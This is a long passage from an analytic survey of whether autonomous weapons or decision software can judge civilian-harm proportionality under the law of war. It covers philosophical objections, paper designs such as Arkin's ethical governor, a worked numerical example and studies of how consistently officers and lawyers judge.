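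Machine learning weakens the first step because programmers no longer have to state the principles. A system can instead work out patterns from a large set of sample cases. Danaher made this reply, and added that engineers might one day copy the workings of a human brain in silicon. He also warned that claims about what artificial intelligence can never do tend to be disproved, and progress over the following eleven years has supported this warning. Purves and his colleagues had answered that their claim was about machines in general, so no future advance would change it if it was true, but this gives no extra reason to believe the claim.

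A system that learns from cases does not need a complete rulebook, but someone still has to supply the cases. Zając doubts that military lawyers and ethicists could assemble a good enough set of properly solved cases. A hospital that trains software to find tumours can check its labels against later biopsies, but no similar check exists for judgements about whether civilian harm is excessive. A system trained on experts' answers would therefore learn to predict what those experts say, which may be useful, but much less so if the experts disagree.

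Systems that learn can also struggle with new cases. If every warehouse in a district has stood empty at night, a system may learn to expect no casualties there. If a flood then drives families into one of them, the system may treat it like the others because none of its past cases linked floods with people sheltering in warehouses. A commander also learns from past cases and might miss the families as well. The original argument was about what is possible in principle, but once machines can learn, the question is whether officers or software notice the relevant fact more often, which trials could measure.

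A trained network is more flexible than a list of rules, but its reasoning is harder to check against the law before anyone relies on it. A legal adviser cannot read through the network to find a bad rule, as they could with a written list.

Human judgement that nobody has written down is hard to check as well. MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, argues that the values behind the rule of law favour automating its application, including in war. Commanders' habits give this view some support. Zając, drawing on Haque and others, writes that commanders tend to overrate the advantage of the moves they prefer and to value their own troops' lives above those of civilians, especially enemy civilians. A vague standard leaves room for both tendencies. Automation alone would not remove these biases, since a system could learn them from commanders' past decisions,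 but testers could look for them by running thousands of invented cases through the system.

### Whether the decider must understand what a death is

In a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked whether it would be wrong to let autonomous weapons decide whom to kill even if they could obey the law of war and save lives on average. He held that a human being somewhere has to take the decision to use lethal force and "internalize" the cost of each life lost. Machines, he wrote, "lack morality and mortality" (quoted in Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2013). He concluded that if delegating the decision is wrong in itself, no level of technical competence can justify it.

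The report draws on the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argues that the law of war implicitly requires a human decision to kill, and that every death caused by an automated decision is therefore arbitrary. Wagner, whose objections are mostly about what machines can do, also ends by asking whether such systems should be allowed to kill people at all.

One argument holds that anyone who accepts another person's death must do so for reasons that reflect what that person loses, and that only someone who understands what a death is can act for such reasons. On this view, a machine handles a death as a number, so it cannot properly accept one, even when it reaches the same answer as a good officer. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser defend a similar position with the example of a soldier who has no moral feelings but follows every rule. They think autonomous weapons should cause the same unease that most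 people would feel about an army that recruited such soldiers as a matter of policy.

The dignity argument is harder to apply to the proportionality rule because the people who die are bystanders. Nobody selects them as targets, and the commander seldom knows who they are. An officer approving a strike on a fuel depot may have only an estimate of four civilian deaths, the same information a machine would have. If dignity requires attention to each person as an individual, human commanders often fail to give it. But the officer can still understand that the figure means four people whom others will mourn, and call off the strike for that reason. This is a real contribution, but a smaller one than Heyns describes.

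Skerker, Purves and Jenkins observe in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that, even for soldiers who are the intended target, critics have found it hard to explain why being killed by a machine should be morally much different from being killed by a person.

Supporters of automation reply that potential victims have more reason to care about how many of them die than about what goes on in the decider's mind. In Danaher's hypothetical example, a soldier with sound moral judgement but slow reactions picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, while a machine with no grasp of moral reasons does so 5 per cent of the time. It is hard to tell the people living nearby that they should prefer the soldier. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that such machines are achievable. According to Schieman's (2022) account of his argument, robots would feel no anger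 or fear, would take in more information, and could be set to be more cautious about civilian harm. Heyns accepts part of this in his report. A robot does not need to shoot first to protect itself, so it can move closer and wait until someone fires at it.

Purves and his colleagues present their objection as a strong reason against autonomous weapons, not as grounds for an absolute ban, and they concede that saving enough lives could outweigh it. This is more defensible than Heyns's position, because treating the objection as overriding would mean accepting additional civilian deaths so that a human being decides on them.

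The reply is also incomplete, because Danaher's percentages count errors in picking targets, which investigators can often establish afterwards. Nobody can calculate an error rate for judgements about excessive harm without first agreeing on the right answers. Supporters could instead measure whether machines achieve the same military results with fewer civilian deaths. Fewer deaths would be a powerful reason to use the machines, but would mainly show that they are good at precautions in attack, which do not involve judging whether harm is excessive.

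### Judgement as something a person does

A further argument applies when a human makes the final decision. On this view, judging proportionality requires the commander to find out what can be known, decide which facts matter, weigh them, and accept the decision as their own. A program that displays "proportionate" gives an answer without any of this. The commander may then sign the order without anyone having weighed the facts.

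Software that only supplies information can displace judgement in a milder way. If a program picks twelve of ten thousand reports to show a commander and leaves out the one about families in the warehouse, the selection has already determined part of the decision, even though the program recommended nothing. Officers and lawyers develop the standard of the reasonable military commander by arguing about real strikes and learning from one another what is acceptable. A program trained on old decisions could also keep that standard as it was when those decisions were made.

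Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff College, warn in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* that officers who repeatedly defer to software may lose practical wisdom, even if the software improves their decisions. Practical wisdom, which Aristotle called *phronesis*, is the ability to see what matters morally in a particular situation and to choose well, and people acquire it by practice. Ringquist and Thompson call its loss moral deskilling. They discuss the Israeli army's use of AI in Gaza but not whether its officers lost any skill there, so deskilling remains a prediction. They do not want commanders to reject the technology, since habitually ignoring a tool that could improve decisions would also be imprudent.

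The best answer to the argument from agency is that commanders have never done all of this work themselves. Analysts estimate the casualties, and Zając sees no reason why one person cannot make a valid judgement based on a forecast by another person or a program. If judges had to make their own forecasts, lawyers and ethicists, few of whom can calculate blast damage, could not judge any case. Chapa (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle*, goes further, arguing that armed forces have a moral obligation, whenever possible, to improve commanders' ability to predict the good and harm an action will do. On that view, armed forces would fail in their duty if they refused a better forecasting tool for the sake of the commander's agency.

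This answer works for forecasts, whose reliability a commander can learn from experience, but less well for recommendations on whether civilian harm would be excessive. A staff officer who advises that forty deaths are acceptable has to defend that view to the commander in person, and may change it. A program can also give reasons when asked, but no one has personally vouched for them. The argument from agency is therefore strongest against software that recommends whether to accept the harm, and weak against software that counts the people in a building.

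### Zając's three ways to comply

Zając accepts much of the case against machine judgement. He thinks software can estimate civilian harm, which he regards as mostly a matter of physics, but he thinks judging whether that harm is excessive requires human-level intelligence and understanding of the world. He wrote this in 2023, and his proposals do not depend on it remaining true. He asks whether people could make the judgement for the weapon in advance.

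The simplest approach, close to what the ICRC recommends, is to use autonomous weapons only where they will not harm civilians. Zając thinks that most fighting at sea and nearly all fighting in the air would qualify, along with some operations in deserts, jungles, polar regions and fortified zones. An autonomous weapon could also take risks to protect civilians that no commander would ask a soldier to take, because losing a machine is more acceptable than losing a soldier.

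Wagner and Zając both conclude that autonomous weapons would be acceptable only against remote targets with few civilians nearby. Wagner, writing earlier, thought this restriction would make them ineffective for most operations. Zając replies that air and naval superiority is what military planners most want. They disagree mainly about which wars armies will fight, since a force fighting insurgents in a city would gain little from weapons it could use only over the sea.

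Where civilians are present, Zając would let a commander decide in advance how much harm would be excessive for one identified target, such as a particular rail junction, and set that as the limit. When the weapon arrives, it estimates the harm from the strike and aborts if the estimate exceeds the limit. Human pilots already carry out strikes on similar terms. Zając adds that a pilot who wants the mission to succeed may estimate the harm too low, and that a machine has no such motive. A preset limit can go out of date, perhaps within an hour for a building at the centre of the enemy's defences but probably not within a day for a rail link.

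Zając's most contested proposal develops an idea that Schmitt and Thurnher also defended: a preset limit on civilian deaths for each kind of target. In a long war of attrition, commanders would decide every few days how many civilian deaths they would accept to destroy a typical tank, gun or air-defence vehicle on a given part of the front. Zając calls these limits "price tags", a phrase he takes from a critic, the legal scholar Daniele Amoroso. The weapon would then search for such targets by itself. It could not tell whether a particular tank was about to break through the line, so it would give no weight to the extra military advantage of destroying that tank. Zając therefore expects the weapon to be more cautious than a human crew.

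Zając notes that destroying a tank gains little if the enemy is about to surrender or the crew has abandoned it, and that a machine may not be able to tell. In those cases the tag is too high, and the weapon may kill civilians for almost no military gain. Zając answers that soldiers make the same mistakes, and that commanders must allow for the machine's error rate when they set the tag. That is reasonable where they know the error rate, but an enemy who learns how the weapon works could raise that rate by leaving wrecks beside apartment blocks.

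Amoroso objects that price tags reduce the rule to arithmetic, and cites the lawyer Louise Doswald-Beck's remark that nobody can say a factory is worth a certain number of civilians. Zając agrees that nobody can defend an exact figure such as 241, but argues that human commanders could not apply the rule either if nobody could say that one number is clearly too high and a lower one is not. He also compares price tags with the formulas that decided who received COVID vaccines first. Few people would have wanted local doctors to make those decisions by intuition, and specialists with time to think wrote better rules.

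The comparison with vaccines is helpful but incomplete. The vaccine formulas were meant to help everyone in the queue, whereas a commander who sets the number of civilian deaths to accept per target belongs to one side of a war, and the civilians at risk often belong to the other. A limit of one civilian death per tank also permits two hundred deaths if the weapons find two hundred tanks in crowded places, and nobody may have considered whether that total was acceptable. A commander could reduce this problem by capping the total as well.

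Because people make all the comparisons in these schemes, the machine needs neither a common unit nor a complete moral code. The schemes only partly satisfy Heyns. A commander who approves a single target has considered a real place and the people likely to be there, but someone who decides in advance how many civilians may die for a tank has accepted those deaths without knowing where or how often they will happen.

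### Proportionality as a virtue

Preset values for civilian harm are only as good as the agreement behind them. In *In Bello Proportionality* (2022), de Wijze, Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan start from an earlier study in which experts on the ethics or law of war could not agree on how many civilian deaths an attack could justify. They conclude that such experts may be unable to give practical guidance. They suggest viewing proportionality through virtue ethics, the tradition going back to Aristotle that puts a person's character and practical wisdom before rules.

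This approach would put less weight on the number of deaths a commander accepted than on how the commander reached the decision. A good commander would look for reasons not to strike, listen to an adviser who objected, and take the deaths seriously without being paralysed by them. Many armed forces already teach virtue alongside rules, partly because soldiers who follow rules without thinking can do something plainly unjust. The approach also fits the law, which uses the standard of a reasonable commander instead of a numerical limit on civilian deaths.

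Treating proportionality as a virtue of persons gives weak support to the case against machines. A program lacks such a virtue by definition, even if it always chooses as a wise commander would. Someone who doubts that a human must decide will not accept a definition that assumes it. This approach also makes decisions hard for civilians to predict, because one conscientious commander could accept three civilian deaths and another thirty for the same target. An investigator can check whether a commander sought information and considered alternatives, but these are largely precautions the law already requires.

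Because the experts disagree, engineers have no agreed answers to train a machine on. The disagreement also makes it harder for commanders and lawyers to claim that they can identify the right answer and a machine cannot.

### What better technology could change

Better technology could defeat the objection from uncodifiability, and has already removed its main premise. The remaining doubts are whether there are enough good cases and whether a system can notice new facts. Wagner's example raises a similar doubt. Soldiers are entering a compound when some boys run towards them after a ball. The boys carry the kirpan, a dagger that Sikhs wear for religious reasons, and their father is shouting at them to stay back. In 2012 Wagner thought robots were far from being able to tell this scene from an attack. That claim was about the machines of the time, and a system that reliably interpreted such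 scenes would refute it.

Neither people nor machines have a common unit for comparing civilian lives with military advantage, and no technical advance will provide one. The lack of a unit is therefore no reason to prefer a commander to a machine. Even with a more capable machine, someone would have to choose which human comparisons of lives and military advantage it should follow, and governments and commanders would have to defend that choice to the people living in the areas being bombed.

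A machine cannot refute the argument from reasons by performing well, because causing fewer deaths does not prove that it understands what a death is. At most, the reduction in deaths can outweigh the objection. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser do not rule out a machine with real moral judgement, but they think it would raise deeply troubling questions of its own.

The argument from agency gets stronger as the technology improves. A commander has good reason to check a program that is wrong one time in five, but if it is wrong one time in a thousand, checking seems like a waste of time. The officer who has to catch the rare error will then have had very little practice at checking.

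## Attempts to build a system that makes the judgement

A few engineers and lawyers have written out the steps a weapon could follow to get from sensor data to permission to fire. The designs described here exist only on paper and in simulation. They are still useful evidence because a program needs a number or rule at every step, and readers can check where each one came from.

### Arkin's ethical governor

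Ronald Arkin's laboratory at Georgia Tech built the best-known early prototype in 2009, with money from the US Army Research Office. Arkin called it an ethical governor, after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within safe limits. It sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out. When the software proposes to fire, the governor allows, changes or blocks the action. If it blocks an attack, it reports which rule the attack would have broken.

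The governor first turns sensor data into statements such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a hospital". It then checks these statements against a list of prohibitions, drawn from the law of war and the mission's orders, and a list of obligations, such as engaging enemy convoys, drawn only from the orders. The governor permits an attack only if it breaks no prohibition and at least one obligation applies, so a robot without orders to attack does not fire even on a lawful target.

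An attack that passes these checks goes to a routine for proportionality:

1. Take the weapon most likely to destroy the target.
2. Find the release points from which it would do so, and discard any that break a prohibition.
3. Estimate the casualties and the damage to buildings for each remaining point, and keep the point with the lowest total.
4. Compare that total with the most that the target's importance allows.
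5. If the total is too high, or no release point remains, repeat the search with the next most effective weapon. If no weapon remains, do not fire.

People rate the military necessity of destroying the target from 1 to 5, and the fourth step uses this rating to limit civilian harm. The governor permits no civilian harm at level 1, low harm at level 2, medium harm at levels 3 and 4, and high harm at level 5. Arkin's team described these limits as purely hypothetical, but any working version would need a similar table. The software only looks up the answer in the table, which already contains the whole judgement about excess. Because no category is above "high", this step never blocks an attack at level 5, however many civilians it would kill. Zając sees the same problem of vague categories here as in Wright's smaller grid.

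The team tested the governor on a simulated drone carrying four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs. The targets were small groups of enemy soldiers and vehicles at necessity level 2. The team set the drone's controller to attack every enemy it identified, so that only the governor could stop an attack. In one scenario, soldiers had gathered in a cemetery for a funeral. The governor treated the cemetery as protected cultural property and blocked the attack. In another, a convoy was close to a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a stationary taxi. The governor rejected release points that would damage either building and found one that spared both, although the people in the taxi might die.

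These runs showed that the code applied its rules as written, which is weak evidence that it can judge proportionality. The cemetery result came from a ban on attacking a type of place, so the governor did not weigh civilian harm against military advantage. In the convoy run, people had already decided that a level 2 target justified low harm, and the software classed the possible deaths in the taxi as low harm. The team also assumed that sensors could reliably tell soldiers from civilians, and it did not compare the governor's answers with those of officers.

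The convoy run also shows a weakness in the search, which starts with the most effective weapon and stops at the first acceptable result. In the team's invented weapon data, the bomb had a 90 per cent chance of success against a small convoy and could harm civilians up to 2,000 feet away. A missile had a 20 per cent chance and could harm civilians up to 20 feet away. The routine accepted the bomb, so it never tried the missiles. Preferring the bomb might be lawful, since a single missile would probably fail. But if each missile's chance is independent, four of them would have had a 59 per cent chance of at least one success, and a careful planner would have considered that before endangering the taxi.

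*Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) criticised the governor as a bottleneck that could make a weapon militarily ineffective. The governor could only restrict attacks proposed by other software, and it did not learn by itself, so people had to make every adjustment. For proportionality, this dependence on people may be an advantage, because officers can read and change the table. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) concluded that no known ethical governor could make the inference needed to judge proportionality. Arkin's prototype is consistent with that conclusion, since it takes the answer from a table that people filled in.

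Schieman argues more generally that following law is harder than such designs assume, because legal rules differ in kind, their words shift in meaning, and applying them can require reasoning about everything the agent knows. Language models have since made shifts in meaning much easier to handle. The need to reason so broadly remains a problem for any system that checks a fixed list of statements, because a relevant fact may not be on the list.

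### A device that performs every targeting test

In May 2022, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers proposed a more complete design in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, a paper for COINE, an online workshop on multi-agent systems. To answer the claim that no machine could follow the law of war, they designed a hypothetical device that performs every legal test in the targeting cycle. They called the design deliberately optimistic and did not claim that anyone could build each part.

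The device needs intelligence about the situation, the commander's goals and a list of what treaties forbid. It then works as follows:

1. List the possible attacks, each a combination of target, weapon and method of delivery.
2. Predict the possible results of each attack and how likely they are.
3. Score each result for military advantage and for its effect on civilians.
4. Multiply the scores by the probabilities and add them up, which gives each attack an expected advantage and an expected harm.
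5. Remove attacks that break a treaty, miss the commander's goals, fail the proportionality test or fail either of two tests for reducing harm.
6. Rank the remaining attacks by military advantage.

The proportionality test is a single line. If IH is the expected incidental harm and MA is the expected military advantage, an attack passes when

IH / MA ≤ p

where p is the most harm per unit of advantage that is not excessive. Kwik and colleagues do not give p a value.

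The scores in step 3 are as important as p. Kwik and colleagues suggest having human annotators grade sample results and training a statistical model to predict their grades. They accept an opaque neural network here because the law does not require commanders to explain such valuations precisely either. The legal tests, however, should remain explicit rules that an investigator can follow.

This separation would let an investigator see that an attack scored 0.7 against a limit of 0.5 and should not have gone ahead. But the investigator might not be able to find out why the network gave a bridge 40 points for military advantage instead of 20, and officers and lawyers are most likely to disagree about scores like these. Also, if annotators grade advantage out of 100 instead of 10, the ratio becomes ten times smaller, and the limit, p, has to shrink with it. Whoever writes the annotators' instructions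 therefore helps to decide how many civilians may die, and a commander who knows only that p is 0.5 cannot tell how many that is.

The test for minimising harm selects the attack with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage, which may not be the attack that harms the fewest people. It would select an attack with 10 expected deaths and 100 points of advantage over one with 2 expected deaths and 10 points. The test also leaves only one attack unless several tie, so the final ranking is rarely needed. A designer could fix this by comparing only attacks with similar advantage, as the device already does when it chooses between targets.

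Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023) present a longer version of the design in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*. They consider scoring harm and advantage the main difficulty, and comparing the scores easier. A commander could supply the scores, or a trained system could, though they consider the second option much more controversial. They point out that people would influence even the trained system, through its formulas or its labelled examples, but they leave open whether that amounts to human control. They also say that a commander could use a single module, for instance as a proportionality adviser, and would remain legally responsible for the attack.

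The 2022 workshop paper included no test of the model. A follow-up that December, *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?*, reported an experimental verification. Experiments can show whether software applies its formulas correctly, but not what value p should have.

An army that used such a device would still have to choose a value. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, argues that coding the law turns qualitative judgements into quantitative ones, and that the law itself becomes more definite as armed forces use these systems. If an army used the same value for ten years, its officers might come to treat it as the legal limit, although no treaty contains it.

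### A worked example

This example and its figures are invented. A commander wants to destroy a rocket launcher in a town and has two options. Option A has a 0.9 probability of destroying it and 6 expected civilian deaths. Option B has a 0.6 probability and 2 expected deaths.

Suppose the commander would accept 5 civilian deaths for the certain destruction of the launcher. Multiplying 5 by each option's probability of success gives the number of deaths it can justify. For A this is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which is less than the 6 expected deaths, so A fails. For B it is 0.6 × 5 = 3, which is more than the 2 expected deaths, so B passes.

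If the commander values the launcher at 8 deaths instead, both options pass, because the limit is now 7.2 expected deaths for A and 4.8 for B. Only the commander's valuation has changed. A passes at any value above about 6.7, so two officers who agree on every fact can still disagree about whether A is lawful. The result also depends on the forecast. At a value of 8, A would fail if the expected deaths were more than a fifth higher than the estimate.

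| Number | Kind | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 probability of success | Forecast | Weapons specialists or their software |
| 6 and 2 expected deaths | Forecast | Staff or software preparing the collateral damage estimate |
| 5 or 8 acceptable deaths | Value judgement | The commander |
| Multiplying deaths by their probability | Choice about what the rule means | The designer, ideally on legal advice |

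More than one option can pass the proportionality test, so a system also needs a way to choose between them. At a value of 8, a search like Arkin's would start with A, the more effective option, and choose it because it is acceptable. The minimisation test of Kwik and colleagues would choose B, because it causes less harm for each unit of advantage. B is the better choice on the commander's own valuation. Choosing A instead raises the chance of success by 0.3 but adds 4 expected deaths, which is about 13 deaths for each additional launcher destroyed, more than the commander's value of 8. If the launcher cannot move, the commander could also use B and repeat it only if the first strike failed. That would give a 0.84 chance of success with 2.8 expected deaths, provided the second strike carried the same risks as the first.

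Suppose that B's 2 expected deaths are a 5 per cent chance of killing 40 people and a 95 per cent chance of killing nobody. The average is still 2, so B still passes at either value. Many commanders would nevertheless hesitate. If "expected" means "probable", however, this attack has no expected deaths. Zurek and colleagues let their device ignore results whose probability falls below a set threshold. They intend this for very unlikely results, but with a threshold of 6 per cent the calculation would leave out the 40 deaths. A designer using the same forecast could instead forbid any attack with more than a 1 per cent chance of killing 20 people, and B would fail.

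The 5 per cent may also reflect uncertainty about a fact that somebody could check, such as whether forty people are sheltering in a basement beside the launcher. If a drone could find out in ten minutes, the duty to take precautions may require the commander to wait. The estimate would then change from an average of 2 to either 0 or 40, and at 40 the attack would fail the proportionality test by a wide margin.

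Zając cites a proposal by Homayounnejad to program some changes in a target's value beforehand, for instance based on how many other targets the force has already destroyed. A launcher might be worth 8 civilian deaths while the enemy has enough launchers to stop an advance, and 5 once most of them are gone. The weapon would update the number itself, but it would follow a schedule that people had written.

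### Newer designs

More recent work mostly changes how the numbers are produced or combined. A commander cannot judge every decision in thousands of simulated battles, so Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, developed formulas that set the relative weight of protecting friendly forces and of proportionality during the simulation. The commander approves the measurements beforehand and chooses from a few options at the end. They add that an autonomous weapon could use the same method to decide whether to fire. The US Department of Defense partly funded the work.

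The formulas set each factor's weight by how much its scores vary. According to Akay and colleagues, if casualties are high in every scenario, they help less to tell the options apart and should count for less. This makes sense for sorting options but is a poor guide to a factor's moral importance, since civilian deaths would lose weight in battles where every option kills many people. Their first formula also contradicts their own principle. They argue that a factor should count for less when its scores vary to a similar degree in each scenario, but the formula gives such a factor more weight.

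Their example compares two scenarios for using an autonomous weapon. In the first, protecting friendly forces matters most, and the second is ethically more complex. The first formula gives force protection a weight of 0.54 and proportionality 0.46, and scores the first scenario higher, at 9.94 to 8.92. A second formula, which includes an expert's prior estimates, changes the weights to 0.07 and 0.93 and scores the second scenario higher, at 9.86 to 4.77. Akay and colleagues take this as evidence that human judgement matters. But the second formula gives more weight to whichever factor departs further from the expert's estimates. The expert never said that proportionality was thirteen times as important as force protection, and a modest difference on proportionality was enough to reverse the ranking.

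*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) simulated an officer and a program assessing proportionality together. The fictional operation was a cyberattack that would disable a coastal city's air defences for an hour but might also cut hospital data links. Equations modelled the officer's expertise, the program's competence, their shared understanding, the officer's trust and workload, and the authority given to the program. The proportionality score was positive for only 44 per cent of the planning hour, so the model's output was to delay, abort or replan the attack.

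Maathuis and Cools consider the model effective because it behaved as they expected from military doctrine. But the result is hard to interpret as a proportionality assessment. Military advantage in the model depends partly on how much authority the program has, so it turned negative when trust collapsed. Disabling an air-defence network does not become less useful because an officer has stopped trusting the planning software. The legal test also does not depend on the share of an hour for which an attack looked acceptable. The simulation is more informative about when a team should stop relying on its software than about how much harm is excessive.

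*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) traces the development of these systems from Arkin's governor, through programs that simulate the consequences of an action before taking it, to recent hybrids that combine learned risk estimates with explicit rules. It proposes judging a machine's behaviour over time by keeping a running total of its departures from acceptable conduct. Weapons that check attacks one at a time could use something similar. Twenty strikes like the risky version of B would each pass at a value of 5, but together they would have a 64 per cent chance of killing forty people at least once. A running total could show this risk accumulating, although a person would still have to decide what total was too high.

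### Power to veto and power to approve

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, would give the machine a smaller role. People would choose the target and order the strike. The weapon could not start an attack, but it would abort one if it unexpectedly detected a protected symbol such as a red cross, a protected site or a sign of surrender. They hope this would prevent accidents such as the one at Grdelica. They contrast this design with Arkin's governor, which has to reason about everything the law permits.

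Arkin's governor also works by blocking attacks, so whether it only vetoes attacks or in effect approves them depends on who has judged the attack before the software checks it. If an officer has assessed a strike and the software does not block it, the strike goes ahead on the officer's judgement. If another program proposed the strike, nobody has assessed it, and the governor in effect approves it by not blocking it.

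A system with only a veto avoids most of the objections to machine judgement. A person has decided on the attack, as the ICRC requires, and accepted the expected deaths, as Heyns wanted. The machine does not need a common unit for lives and military advantage to recognise a hospital. Gaps in its rules are also less dangerous. If the designers forgot a type of protected building, the civilians inside are no worse off than with an ordinary bomb, as long as the officer did not take more risks expecting the weapon to catch mistakes.

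The veto that Galliott and Scholz propose contributes little to proportionality, though, because apartment buildings carry no protective symbol and most civilians are not in hospitals. A stronger version would enforce a preset limit on deaths, like the one Zając proposes for identified targets. A commander could set a limit of 3 deaths when approving option B. If a bus then stopped beside the launcher and the machine's forecast rose to 9, the weapon would abort the attack.

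A veto can still do harm if the weapon mistakes a tarpaulin for a red cross, because the launcher survives and may go on shelling a town. An enemy could also paint false symbols on military vehicles. Galliott and Scholz answer that this is illegal, that surveillance and checks with the Red Cross could expose it, and that the weapon should react only to protected objects the planners did not already know about. They also discuss research on altered images. One team changed stop signs so that a program classified every one as a speed-limit sign, but another found that programs that first had to locate the sign in the scene still recognised it every time. Galliott and Scholz concede that the question needs more research.

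A system that can approve attacks avoids the practical objections to a veto. It can attack a launcher that no officer knew about, and it does not need an officer to be available. But it faces the legal and moral objections in full. People must either have put one of Zając's price tags on launchers in advance or have let the system work out a value from examples. If its rules have a gap, the system can kill people whose deaths nobody considered.

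Zając describes a way to divide the assessment between weapon and commander where the enemy jams most communications. The weapon finds a target and sends its forecast of civilian harm in a very small message. The commander then decides whether that harm would be excessive, using current information about a real target. The weapon also needs a default for when no reply arrives. If it aborts, the decision stays with the commander, but if it fires, it has approved the attack itself.

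## How consistently officers and lawyers judge

People would have to supply the numbers in Arkin's table, Zając's price tags and the ratio p, so it matters how much competent officers and lawyers would agree on them. A few researchers have measured such agreement by asking people to judge hypothetical strikes.

### Two targets and a limit on deaths

In *Unreliable protection* (2020), Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues asked 289 academics from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers and 960 members of the American public how many civilian deaths could be justified in each of two attacks. The academics had all published on the law or ethics of war. Three of the researchers, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, had already published the scenarios and most of the figures in a Hebrew report, *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate*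 (2019).

In both scenarios, country B has invaded country A without justification, and after two weeks of fighting A's army gets a chance to strike. In one, the target is B's general headquarters, and destroying it would considerably damage B's ability to run the war. In the other, it is a small air base. B has two more, so losing it would only reduce B's air attacks in the area. Both targets are close to a densely populated district, the opportunity will probably be gone by the next day, and A has no less harmful way to get the same result. Participants who accepted that the target was lawful could allow the attack only if it endangered no civilians, allow it almost regardless of how many civilians it would kill, give the highest number of civilian deaths they would accept, or say that they could not give a reasoned answer.

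No experiment can establish whether such an answer is true, so the researchers tested reliability instead. They checked whether people in the same group gave similar numbers (convergence), whether people allowed more deaths for the more valuable target (sensitivity), and whether irrelevant details changed the answers (bias). Those details were the order of the scenarios, whether the attack was in the past or the future, and whether the text mentioned a figure of 30 deaths.

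The academics and officers did well on sensitivity, accepting more deaths on average for the headquarters than for the air base. The public's answers showed no reliable difference between the two. The academics and officers also chose the two extreme options less often than the public did, as people who understood the rule would be expected to. But the academics and officers who gave a number disagreed widely. The table gives each group's median and, in brackets, the range covered by the middle half of its answers.

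| Group | Deaths accepted for the headquarters | Deaths accepted for the air base |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 (50–500) | 50 (15–100) |
| Officers | 50 (30–200) | 50 (20–100) |
| Public | 47.5 (10–100) | 40 (12–100) |

A quarter of the officers who gave a number for the headquarters would have accepted at most 30 civilian deaths, and another quarter would have accepted 200 or more. Neither the academics' disciplines nor the officers' combat experience explained the disagreement.

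Nationality explained some of the disagreement. For the headquarters, the middle half of the American officers' answers spanned 950 deaths, compared with 83 for the Israeli officers. The Americans also named higher numbers, and American academics differed from other academics in the same way. Statman and colleagues proposed that a group agrees well enough if this range is no larger than its median answer. No national group met that standard for either target. Academics from outside the United States came closest, with a range 1.15 times their median for the headquarters, while the American officers' range was 5.43 times theirs.

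In the Israel Democracy Institute's English summary, *Study Reveals*, Statman says Israeli officers are far less tolerant of civilian casualties than their international counterparts. The only other officers in the study were American, and both groups answered questions about an imaginary war between two regular armies, so their answers are poor evidence of how either army fights.

Part of the spread may come from how people handle large numbers. The difference between 10 and 20 deaths feels bigger than the difference between 510 and 520, so the answers of people who think in hundreds will vary more than those of people who think in tens. Quist's *The Problem with Proportionality in War* summarises work by the psychologist Paul Slovic and the legal scholar Amichai Cohen, who describe a related effect called psychic numbing, in which each life seems to matter less as the total rises. They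 add that officials tend to favour national security over foreign lives because that choice is easier to defend afterwards.

The study has two weaknesses. First, only 66 of the 289 academics and 99 of the 234 officers gave a number for the headquarters. Some of the others had rejected the target or chosen an extreme option, but many presumably declined to answer, which a commander cannot do. Second, the evidence on bias is weak. Statman and colleagues report that irrelevant details influenced the academics and the public but not the officers. But none of these effects reaches the usual 5 per cent level of significance in their statistical model, and the 123 officers who gave at least one number are too few to rule out a moderate bias.

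It is also unclear what the participants disagreed about. In a response published with the Hebrew report, the jurist Mordechai Kremnitzer attributes the disagreement to the vagueness of the rule, conflicting moral intuitions about killing civilians, and different estimates of what each attack would gain. Two officers might agree on how many deaths a decisive attack could justify and still give different numbers, because one thinks that losing its headquarters would cripple an army and the other thinks a deputy would take over within the hour. Better military analysis, by people or software, could narrow disagreements about what an attack would gain, but not moral disagreements about how many deaths that gain would justify.

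### Lawyers on targeted killing

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2016), Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon gave each of 331 Israeli lawyers one of 16 versions of a plan to kill suspected terrorists. Half the lawyers were master's students and the rest worked in the public or private sector. The versions combined four purposes, from punishing the suspects to preventing a severe attack by senior operatives, with four levels of risk to people's rights.

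Several facts affected the lawyers' judgments. They were 20 percentage points more likely to judge the plan proportionate when its purpose was prevention rather than punishment, and almost 24 points more likely when the suspects' car was in a non-urban area rather than a city. Making the attack to be prevented more severe had no detectable effect, which is surprising because averting that harm is a large part of the benefit of such a strike.

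The lawyers' politics mattered more than any of these facts. They placed themselves on a scale from right to left, which in Israel largely corresponds to hawkish and dovish views of the Arab-Israeli conflict. After adjusting for the version of the plan and other differences, the researchers estimated that hawks would judge a plan proportionate 90.9 per cent of the time, centrists 78.1 per cent and doves 52.1 per cent. This is a correlation, since researchers cannot assign politics at random. They found no sign that hawks and doves responded differently to the facts. A lower risk to bystanders made both groups more willing to approve, but hawks were more willing overall.

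A more structured procedure did not reduce the political gap between hawks and doves. The lawyers answered separate questions about whether the goal was worthy, whether the plan would achieve it, whether it would do so with the least harm to rights, and whether the gain was in proportion to that harm. Counting a plan as proportionate only if it passed all four tests lowered the approval rate, but the gap remained at least as large. Designers may therefore not settle the judgement by dividing it into explicit steps, because people can disagree at every step.

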